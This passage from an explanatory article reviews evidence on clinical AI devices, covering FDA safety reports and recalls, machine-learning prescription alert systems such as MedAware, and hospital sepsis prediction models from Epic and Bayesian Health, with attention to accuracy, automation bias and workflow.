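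Timing can also affect accuracy. McCradden and colleagues describe a model for detecting respiratory conditions on chest images that did considerably better when the patient already had a chest tube, which is used to treat such conditions. The model would therefore be least accurate before treatment, when a diagnosis is most useful. Moving it from the ward to the emergency department could make it less safe, even if a doctor still confirmed every result.

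Automation bias can leave a clinician only nominally in charge. Wilson and colleagues point out that staff can also do the opposite, checking outputs they are supposed to accept because they distrust them. In two of the hospital alert systems they reviewed, a dedicated staff member dealt with each alert first. Wilson and colleagues judged that success depended as much on workflow design as on the individual steps.

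Harmful advice from a medical AI does not always lead to injury. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model, software that generates text. Reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and in 67 of these the advice reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. The investigators attributed no serious adverse event to the model, so neither the 115 nor the 67 would have been a good estimate of injuries.

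### Safety events reported to the FDA

The most detailed evidence on what goes wrong comes from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device problems. The team that had sorted approved products into assistive and autonomous classes searched it for reports on machine-learning devices from January 2015 to October 2021. They started with a list of 508 devices and checked approval documents and marketing material to confirm that the devices in the reports used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Two researchers classified each event by its consequences and where the main problem arose.

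| Main problem | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the device | 218 | 82% |
| The device's own processing, mostly algorithm errors | 28 | 11% |
| The user's settings, calibration or positioning of the patient | 11 | 4% |
| Use that the instructions exclude | 7 | 3% |

Most of the 82% were failures to capture data, not errors in the data. In 203 of the 218 data problems, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical or electrical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a scan that stopped halfway. Only 15 events, or 6% of all events, involved data with errors, such as images with parts cut off. A single model of breast-imaging machine accounted for 184 events. Among the other 82 events, roughly 40% were data problems, 30% were algorithm errors and 20% were problems with use. Most of these 82 events also began outside the algorithm, but by a much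 smaller margin.

Harm occurred in 43 events (16%). In more than half of these, patients had extra X-rays, usually because a scan had to be repeated. Two reports described deaths. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound machine, and the scan did not show a leaking heart valve. The other was an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, and the manufacturer could not confirm the complaint.

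Problems with use were rare but more likely than device problems to harm a patient. Ten of the 18 use problems did so (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), a ratio of about 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Reporting rules may explain part of this gap. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could have injured someone, but a user error that injures nobody is not a malfunction and may never reach the database.

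Five of the use problems involved a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm when its owners took a reading during a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and the rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack, so all five readings may have been correct. At least one owner delayed seeking help because of the reading. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error because the label lists this limitation. But someone with chest pain wants to know whether she needs an ambulance, and few people in that position will be thinking about the difference between a rhythm and a blocked artery.

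In another case, a user planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop moved the target with an accidental click. The person who reviewed and approved the plan did not notice, and the first treatment was delivered to the wrong place. Most scales would give such a system a low level of autonomy because a human approves the plan, but that approval did not prevent the error.

### Recalls, and what the records miss

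In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. They also collected problem reports from MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reported usage problems, 11 had software problems and 10 had output problems. A device with a reported usage problem had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be very large or absent.

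Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but their data do not quite show this, because a usage problem in a device's record need not be the reason for its recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined causes more directly in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. As MedTech Dive reported, they linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These causes suggest product faults more than user error. Recall records often lack a specific cause. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), "other" and "under investigation by firm" together account for about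 a fifth of the AI recalls.

These figures cannot give a rate of harm, because the databases do not record how often people use each device. Reporting is also uneven, with manufacturers filing 241 of the 266 reports in the MAUDE analysis. In the United States, reporting is mandatory for manufacturers but voluntary for clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026). Many problems probably go unreported. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report or safety notice.

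The labels on the reports are unreliable too. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Cohen (2025) assessed the reports on about 950 devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, but many of these were user errors, such as a customer using expired test strips. The analysis of 266 events had excluded glucose meters because nothing in their approvals indicated machine learning. Researchers therefore have to decide which devices qualify as AI before they can count the incidents.

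### Too long, hard to compare, and nobody responsible

One objection to the second approach is that a hospital manager can remember "level 2" but not a long file on cameras, patient groups and staffing. Manufacturers have also been slow to publish even basic information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that documents for only 42 of 691 devices mentioned any potential risk to health, and 30 mentioned user error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 77 frameworks for governing AI in health organisations, many of limited use in practice.

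A full description can be manageable, however. McCradden and colleagues' description of IDx-DR fits in a one-page table, and a product with one narrow use needs only a few of the billions of combinations in Safavi-Naini and colleagues' scheme. A drug's prescribing information is also long, and nobody proposes replacing it with a single rating from 0 to 5. Full descriptions suit specialists better than busy clinicians, who will still need a summary.

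Long descriptions are also hard to compare, especially if every developer writes them differently. Safavi-Naini and colleagues address this with a shared vocabulary, taking conditions from a standard list of disease codes and roles from a World Health Organization classification. They publish all eight dimensions as machine-readable files, so a hospital could in principle search for every product tested for heart failure in an emergency department. The hospital would learn which products had relevant evidence, but not which was safest. The framework has not yet been tested in practice, and McCradden and colleagues had not evaluated whether their own framework improves care.

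The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. If harm can come from the scanner, the software, the staff or the queue, each party can blame another. A precise list of limits may make this easier, as the heart monitor's manufacturer showed by citing its label. Sebin and Karaman Sebin respond by making people responsible for each stage between a flaw and an injury. For example, the developer and a clinical owner are responsible for the data, while the clinical service, operations staff and safety staff are responsible for the effects on waiting times. Each stage also has a trigger and a response. If referrals exceed capacity, the people in charge must change the threshold, add staff or restrict the system's use.

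This settles who has to act when something goes wrong, but not who pays for an injury. Most stages also have more than one responsible party. Safavi-Naini and colleagues rely on assigned authority instead. Each claim must specify whether the system monitors, assists or replaces a person at that point, and so who has authority over the decision. They warn that the design of a screen can change who actually has that authority, regardless of what was declared. Even so, they would keep a statement of control for each step of the work in the description.

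## Software that flags suspicious prescriptions

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs on a computer, and the software checks each order against fixed rules, such as a maximum daily dose or a list of dangerous drug combinations. A doctor can usually dismiss the resulting alert, and most do. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, cite an override rate of 73% for the national checking system in large Korean hospitals, and rates of 62% to 95% in other countries. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, put the highest rate at 96%. Many overrides are reasonable, because simple rules take little account of the individual patient. But alert fatigue probably leads doctors to dismiss some important alerts too.

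Some newer programs instead flag orders that are unusual for the patient. They still only advise, and their level of autonomy has little effect on how useful they are.

### Rules and outliers

A fixed rule catches the errors its author anticipated. If someone sets a maximum of 10 mg a day for a blood pressure drug, the software will flag 20 mg. Unless someone has also written a rule for it, the software will not flag a normal dose for a patient who has no reason to take the drug, perhaps because the doctor clicked the wrong name in a list. Rules are also hard to write without reliable information, and many drug labels give no dose for children.

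Outlier detection starts from past orders. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes the general method, which has three steps:

1. The software uses historical records to build a model of which drugs and doses are usual for patients with particular features, such as their age or diagnoses.
2. When a doctor writes a new order, the software calculates how probable that order is for that patient.
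3. If the probability is below a set threshold, the software raises an alert.

A hypothetical hospital has records of 20,000 orders of one drug for adults with healthy kidneys: 12,000 for 5 mg, 7,990 for 10 mg and 10 for 50 mg. The estimated probability of a 50 mg order is 10 / 20,000, or 0.05%. If the software flags orders with a probability below 0.1%, it will flag the next 50 mg order, even though nobody entered a maximum dose. With a threshold of 0.01%, it won't. The person who sets the threshold decides how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more errors.

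Simple counting fails when patients differ in several ways at once, because few past patients will match the new one exactly. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, published a method that deals with this. For each of 21 drugs they trained a model on three features: age, weight and daily dose. The model measures how similar a new order *x* is to a past order *xᵢ* with

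k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²),

which equals 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. The model then adds up the similarities, weighting each by a number αᵢ that it learned in training, and subtracts a cut-off ρ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ.

A negative score means the order is unlike the bulk of past orders, and the software flags it. Nagata and colleagues set the model to treat at most about 1% of past orders as outliers.

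In a test, the software flagged 27 of 31 wrong doses that pharmacists at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan had caught before the patient took the drug. One of those it flagged was 40 mg of furosemide, which removes excess fluid, for a baby weighing 460 grams. This was more than 14 times the baby's maximum but is an ordinary adult dose, so it would have passed a single limit set for all patients. The four errors the software missed included a painkiller dose a third above the maximum and a furosemide dose for a 13-year-old that was about 2% of the minimum.

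Nagata and colleagues also created artificial overdoses at twice the maximum dose. The models caught 96% of them, with a positive predictive value of 98.6%. However, half of the orders in this test were errors, compared with 0.01% to 0.44% in the hospital's real records, depending on the drug. The test results imply that the models wrongly flagged about 1.4% of normal orders. At that rate, among 10,000 real orders with 10 such overdoses, the models would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 137 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 7%.

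### The MedAware studies

The best-studied commercial product is MedAware, made by an Israeli company of the same name. Nagata and colleagues believe it was the first on the market to use machine learning to prevent prescription errors. They note that the main hospital study of MedAware does not explain how the machine learning works, probably for commercial reasons.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Gordon Schiff and colleagues (2017) ran the software over old records from two American academic medical centres. Rozenblum and colleagues (2020), in *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors*, did the same and compared the results with the existing rule-based system's alerts. Segal and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events*, used the software live for 16 months on one ward of an Israeli hospital,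 alongside the existing rule-based system.

| | Schiff and colleagues | Rozenblum and colleagues | Segal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Old outpatient records | Old outpatient records | Live use on one ward |
| Scale | 747,985 patients | Outpatient data from 2009 to 2013 | 78,017 orders |
| Alerts | 15,693 | 10,668 | 282 |
| Who judged them | Reviewers, from 300 charts | Reviewers, from 300 charts | The ward's own staff, all alerts |
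| Clinically valid | About 75% | 79.7% | 85% |

The two American studies are not independent. MedCity News reports the same figure of 747,985 for the 2020 study, so a later version of the software seems to have checked largely the same records. Ronen Rozenblum, who led the work, said the algorithm had improved between the two studies. According to MedCity News, MedAware had no part in designing or funding the 2020 study.

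In that study, the existing system would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so the software was finding problems that nobody had written rules for. Rozenblum and colleagues also estimated savings of more than $60 per alert from harm that the software might have prevented. That estimate is hypothetical because the doctors had written these prescriptions years earlier and never saw an alert.

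Segal and colleagues could observe what doctors did. The software raised alerts on 0.4% of orders. Staff judged 85% of the alerts valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to a change in later orders. For 10,000 orders, this gives

- 40 alerts (0.4% of 10,000)
- 34 valid alerts (85% of 40)
- 32 useful alerts (80% of 40)
- about 17 alerts followed by changed orders (43% of 40).

Nagata and colleagues report the same study as 282 alerts and 135 changed or discontinued prescriptions (48% of alerts). The difference hardly matters here, since 135 out of 78,017 is also about 17 per 10,000. A more important limitation is that the study covered a single ward, so its results don't establish how many of those 17 orders a doctor or pharmacist would have changed anyway. Staff who had agreed to try the software also judged whether its alerts were valid.

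Only 17 changes resulted, but doctors had just 40 alerts to read. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a January 2026 collection of case studies, compares MedAware with the older rule-based system at Sheba Medical Center, an Israeli hospital. MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

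The last figure probably means changes per alert. If 43% of MedAware's alerts led to changes, about 5% of the old system's did, which fits the override rates reported elsewhere. On that reading, however, the old system's alerts, some 4,000 per 10,000 orders, would have led to about 200 changes, compared with 17 for MedAware. Some of those 200 may have been trivial, but a hospital that switched off its old rules because doctors ignore 95% of the alerts could still lose more corrections than it gained.

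### Errors that raise no alert

These figures don't measure how many errors the software missed. Measuring that would require checking the orders that raised no alert, which on Segal's ward were 9,960 of every 10,000. Nagata and colleagues cite a systematic review that found prescription errors in 2% of orders or more. At that rate, 10,000 orders would contain at least 200 errors, and 34 valid alerts could cover at most about a sixth of them. The true share could be quite different, because error rates vary between hospitals and many of the errors in such counts are minor.

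The gap is common to the whole field. In *Machine learning for medication error detection*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) found 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. Studies of outlier detection often reported a positive predictive value above 75%, but did not systematically measure recall, the share of real errors that a system catches. More than half of the 22 studies took place at a single centre, and few tested a system outside the hospital where it was developed. Graafsma and colleagues had earlier found ten hospital studies of AI for medication alerts. Only two involved software that hospitals had used in practice, and none included a test at an outside hospital.

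Recall can vary widely among the studies that report it. In the data that Hêche and colleagues collected, a Japanese model for correcting doses of prednisolone, a steroid, caught 95% of the orders that needed correcting, but only 1.3% of its alerts were correct. A French model trained on two million orders caught 46% of the orders in which a pharmacist had stepped in. The standard for what counts as a real error is also unreliable. An American team trained its model to predict which orders doctors would cancel, and estimated that about 70% of cancelled orders were true errors.

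Only one of the 22 studies used large language models, and it tested them on 18 invented cases, so the review doesn't show what current models can do. Hêche and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use machine learning to support human review of prescriptions, not to detect errors independently. This advice is sound because so little is known about the errors that the software misses.

In the newest study, Jeong and colleagues did count the errors their system missed, though only for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. The system combined 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 rules about drug interactions with a machine learning model. Pharmacists at three Korean hospitals reviewed every anticoagulant order in the test periods, whether or not it had triggered an alert. They found 120 errors among 1,880 orders, and the system had flagged all 120. It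 also flagged 402 orders that needed no intervention. Jeong and colleagues advise caution about the perfect score because the test periods lasted only a few days each.

### Low control, constant monitoring

MedAware only advises, so it would be at level 1 on Festor and colleagues' scale, like the stroke alert. But it also checks every order without anyone asking, and keeps checking after the patient has started the drug. No doctor has time to reconsider every prescription on the ward each time a blood pressure reading arrives. The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describes MedAware better, because the software would score high on gathering and analysing information and zero on acting.

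Software that constantly checks prescriptions can change how doctors work even when it raises no alert. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared prescribing with and without alert software. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Most of the missed errors were serious, and some were potentially lethal.

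A doctor can dismiss an alert, but when no alert appears, she may assume the order is fine, even though the software has only checked that it is common enough. This effect could be stronger with outlier detection than with rules, because automation bias tends to grow with accuracy and outlier alerts are usually right. Nobody has measured whether this happened on Segal's ward.

### Records, habits and timing

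How well outlier detection works depends on the records it uses. In Rozenblum and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 92% of alerts accurate based on the structured data alone (coded entries such as diagnoses and test results), but 79.7% clinically valid based on the whole chart. Roughly one alert in eight fit the structured data but was not clinically valid, perhaps because the doctor had explained the unusual order in a written note. Giving the software access to the notes might prevent such alerts, but closer supervision by clinicians would not.

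Errors can also arise when the software retrieves or processes data. Before their main tests, Jeong and colleagues found that their system sometimes retrieved outdated laboratory results and miscalculated how long a treatment had lasted. In those early trials, 87% of alerts were technically correct. Rarely prescribed drugs are a separate problem because there may be too few past orders to establish what is usual. Nagata and colleagues included only drugs with more than 1,000 prescriptions over six years.

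A deeper weakness is that an error looks normal when many doctors make it. For example, Jeong and colleagues cite figures on the newer anticoagulant tablets for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Doctors in Asia prescribe these tablets outside the approved instructions in 32% of cases, compared with 14% in North America. Jeong and colleagues suspect that doctors in Asia fear bleeding more, which would mean the doses are too low. Yet other research links such low doses to more strokes and no fewer major bleeds.

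Software that had learned from a hospital where a third of these orders were too low would treat the low dose as ordinary, while a fixed rule taken from the drug label would flag it every time. If moved to a hospital with different habits, the software could have the opposite problem and repeatedly flag doctors who were following the label. This is a good reason to combine the methods, as Jeong and colleagues did. However, their machine learning component has a similar weakness, because it learned from orders that pharmacists had questioned and so had no examples of errors that pharmacists habitually let pass.

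On Segal's ward, 60% of alerts came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug. Most rule-based checks run only when the doctor writes the order, but these alerts followed later changes in the patient's condition, such as new vital signs, that made a reasonable prescription unsuitable. Of the 40 alerts per 10,000 orders, 24 would come after dispensing. The doctor may have left the ordering screen hours ago, so somebody has to notice the alert, find out whether the patient has taken the drug, and stop the next dose. A hospital could have the same software, at the same level of autonomy, and get little benefit from those 24 alerts because they went to a doctor who had gone home.

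How many alerts are tolerable also depends on who receives them. Jeong and colleagues' system flagged 28% of anticoagulant orders, about 70 times the rate on Segal's ward (that ward's figure covers all drugs), and fewer than a quarter of the alerts led a pharmacist to step in. Doctors who got a pop-up on every fourth order would soon click past it. But these alerts went to a screen used by pharmacists who had to review every order anyway, and the software showed them which 522 of the 1,880 orders to look at first.

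### Alerts that doctors cannot click past

A hospital where clinicians often override alerts can make them harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, from August 2026, describes a hospital whose checking system used three strengths of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the orders they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. Some of this difference comes from the hospital using the strengths for different problems. For instance, wrong doses mostly got a warning, while doubtful reasons for prescribing a drug got only a reminder.

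A randomised trial isolates the effect of control better. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published it in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin, an anticoagulant, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already phoned any doctor who prescribed the two together, but some doctors still prescribed the combination.

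The researchers randomly divided 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals into two groups. One group continued to get phone calls. The other got a pop-up, triggered by a fixed rule, that blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". These clinicians could get round the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type of pneumonia, a reason they gave for only seven alerts.

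The researchers counted the pop-up as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times the other group would have received one. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, so even an alert that blocks the order may become less effective as people get used to it.

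The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get preventive doses. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infections or blood clots caused by the delays, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned the ethics of withholding it from half the clinicians.

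The delays affected four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts, or about one in thirteen. The researchers did not establish how many bleeds the pop-up prevented, so it is unknown whether it did more good than harm. The trial also changed more than the level of control. A pharmacist warned the comparison group by phone, so the timing and source of the warning differed too.

Most autonomy scales have no obvious place for this pop-up. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the computer gains control by choosing and acting, and at level 6 a human has a limited time to veto its action. In Philadelphia the computer could veto a doctor's order but never chose a drug or a dose, so a scale based only on who selects the treatment would rank it with an alert that anyone can dismiss. The veto was dangerous mainly because the rule took so little account of the patients. It had one built-in exception,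 and any other patient who urgently needed both drugs depended on a doctor making a phone call.

Giving MedAware the same power would have a limited effect. For the 24 alerts in 40 that come after dispensing, there is no new order to block, and letting the software cancel a drug that a patient is already taking would be a much bigger step. If 15% of the other 16 in 40 were invalid, as for the alerts overall, a hard stop on Segal's ward would have wrongly blocked about 17 orders during the study. The doctor would also have found it harder to persuade the pharmacist by phone, because the pharmacist could look up a known drug interaction but would have no such reference for an order that was merely unusual.

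## Monitoring hospital patients for sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of death, but early sepsis is easy to miss because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis day and night.

Two of these programs have very different reputations. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by the hospital record software company Epic Systems, became known for missing two-thirds of sepsis cases. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and Bayesian Health now sells, became known for an association with fewer deaths. Yet both monitor records continuously, alert staff and leave treatment to them, so both would be at level 1 on Festor and colleagues'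 scale, like MedAware.

### From a record to an alert

A sepsis model takes data from the patient's record, such as vital signs, blood tests and existing illnesses. Bayesian Health's current product uses 115 items, according to the FDA's clearance summary (2026). The model combines the data into a risk score based on what it learned from past patients. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score crosses a threshold, staff get an alert.

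To test a model, researchers must also decide who had sepsis. A common definition requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated therefore doesn't count as a case, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

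### Two early evaluations

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's first model at an alert threshold of 6. A Johns Hopkins team studied TREWS at five hospitals in and around Maryland.

| | Epic's first model, Michigan | TREWS, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2018 to October 2019 | April 2018 to March 2020 |
| Hospital stays or visits | 38,455 | 469,419 |
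| With sepsis | 2,552 (7%) | 9,805 (2.1%) |
| Flagged by the software | 6,971 (18%) | 31,591 (6.7%) |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 843 (33%) | 8,033 (82%) |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 25% |

TREWS had twice the positive predictive value even though sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients, and lower prevalence normally reduces that value. However, the results aren't directly comparable, because the Johns Hopkins figures include people who only visited the emergency department, while the Michigan figures cover admitted patients, and the two teams defined sepsis differently.

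Michigan's staff had also recognised many cases without help. Of the patients Epic's model flagged, only 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the threshold was low and would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and another research team described 6 as the threshold Epic recommended. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins and how to identify it. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan side called Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise.

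Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The Michigan researchers had measured the system's accuracy, not deaths, so the usual contrast between the two systems compares an accuracy test of Epic's with a mortality study of the other.

### Fewer deaths after a prompt response

The TREWS mortality study followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes the study's analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had started antibiotics. These patients were about 18% less likely to die in hospital if staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Faster treatment is a plausible explanation. In a companion study, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours earlier when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when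 they dismissed it or did not assess it in time.

But every patient in the mortality analysis had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. The patients in the two groups also differed. The companion study found that doctors more often dismissed correct alerts when the patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Some of those patients may have been more likely to die however quickly anyone responded. Statistical adjustment for age and recorded severity reduces this problem, but it can't correct for factors missing from the record, such as a shortage of nurses on the ward.

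The company's announcement, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (Health IT Outcomes, 2026), presents the 18% as the benefit of acting on alerts in time, but the study can't establish that. Two of the TREWS researchers and the university also have a financial interest in the company.

### Signs that staff already suspect sepsis

Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order is accurate but late. TREWS leaves antibiotics out of the medication history it uses.

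*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that Epic's first model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% of the time with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 33% of cases caught in Michigan unless they measure how well the model ranks patients by risk. In that case, 50% would be chance, and the model would have been barely better than that before the blood culture order. In another test of the first model, covering 145,885 visits, the median warning time was zero minutes.

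*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that staff feedback at one hospital led the developers of TREWS to make it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. They knowingly gave up some warning time, but the change meant that doctors could see a problem when they opened the record, and it probably removed some false alarms.

### One model in four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. All four had used the first version, and the only thing they changed in the clinical workflow was which model triggered the alerts. This helps to separate the effect of the model from that of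 the workflow around it.

The new model performed better than the old one everywhere. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. It also depended less on staff having noticed sepsis first. Its ability to rank patients by risk scored 0.82 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in sepsis).

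But the results also varied widely between health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

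A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, in Georgia. MetroHealth, a public safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had less than half Michigan's rate of sepsis but a higher positive predictive value, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% in Michigan. One likely reason is that many of MetroHealth's patients went home within hours, and a patient scored 11 times has fewer chances to cross the threshold by accident than one scored 93 times.

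Wong and colleagues also think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. The first version had a similar weakness. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

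Missing data limit the second version too. Epic advises against relying on its scores in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour, with no blood count available, so they had no reliable score beforehand. The study left these patients out, so the 60% in the table overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model would catch in time.

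TREWS probably depends on the setting where it is used as well. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes applying TREWScore, an earlier model for the most severe form of sepsis, outside the setting where it was developed. It reports difficulties with which patients the model covered, what data it needed and what outcome it predicted.

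### The 2026 clearance

In April 2026, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software for adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Under its intended use, staff should not rely on its flag alone. In the validation study of 7,732 hospital visits and stays, the software flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%) and 784 patients without sepsis, so about 19% of flagged patients had sepsis. A patient could be flagged more than once, and 11.7% of all flags were correct.

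The company had aimed to show with 95% confidence that the software catches more than 80% of cases, but did not. The FDA still cleared the software based on its overall performance. These results look much closer to those of Epic's second version than the two systems' reputations suggest. The comparison may even favor Bayesian Health, because its study counted flags raised shortly after sepsis began as successes, while Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began.

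In its announcement, Bayesian Health calls the product the first cleared system to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The clearance allows that use, but a success rate that includes flags raised after clinicians suspect sepsis can't show how often the software flags it first. The software's inputs also include medications and requests for specialist advice, which can reveal that a clinician is already worried.

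### Who gets the alert, and when

TREWS marks the patient with an icon in the clinician's list instead of interrupting with a pop-up. A nurse can check the alert first and pass it to a doctor. Staff assessed 53% of alerts within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a major health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes much of the difference to the TREWS developers' work with nurses and doctors from the start, but notes that the systems differed in several other ways.

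Responses to TREWS varied even though the software was the same. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than others to assess an alert on a patient with sepsis within three hours. Staff responded more slowly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day, and they were more likely to dismiss correct alerts in the evening and at night. Slower responses leave less time to act before sepsis begins. At Emory, Epic's second version gave a median warning of 1.9 hours, so a three-hour response would come after sepsis had begun in more than half of the correctly flagged patients.

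A randomised trial with 598 emergency patients with sepsis tested an alert together with a notice to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and that patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The alert probably used Epic's first model, because the trial's lead researcher, Yasir Tarabichi, works at MetroHealth, which used that model until 2023. If so, a model with a poor reputation helped patients once a pharmacist also had to respond. Because the trial tested the alert and the notice together, it can't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

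### Randomised trials and deaths

Sepsis alerts generally speed up treatment, but less so where treatment is already fast. In a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, because staff were already quick.

The evidence on deaths is less consistent. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) includes one randomised trial in which a machine learning alert reduced mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. The SCREEN trial, which Critical Care Reviews summarises, introduced electronic sepsis screening to hospital wards in random order, and fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with screening than without it. The trial used a simple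 clinical score, not machine learning, so it supports screening more than it supports any particular model.

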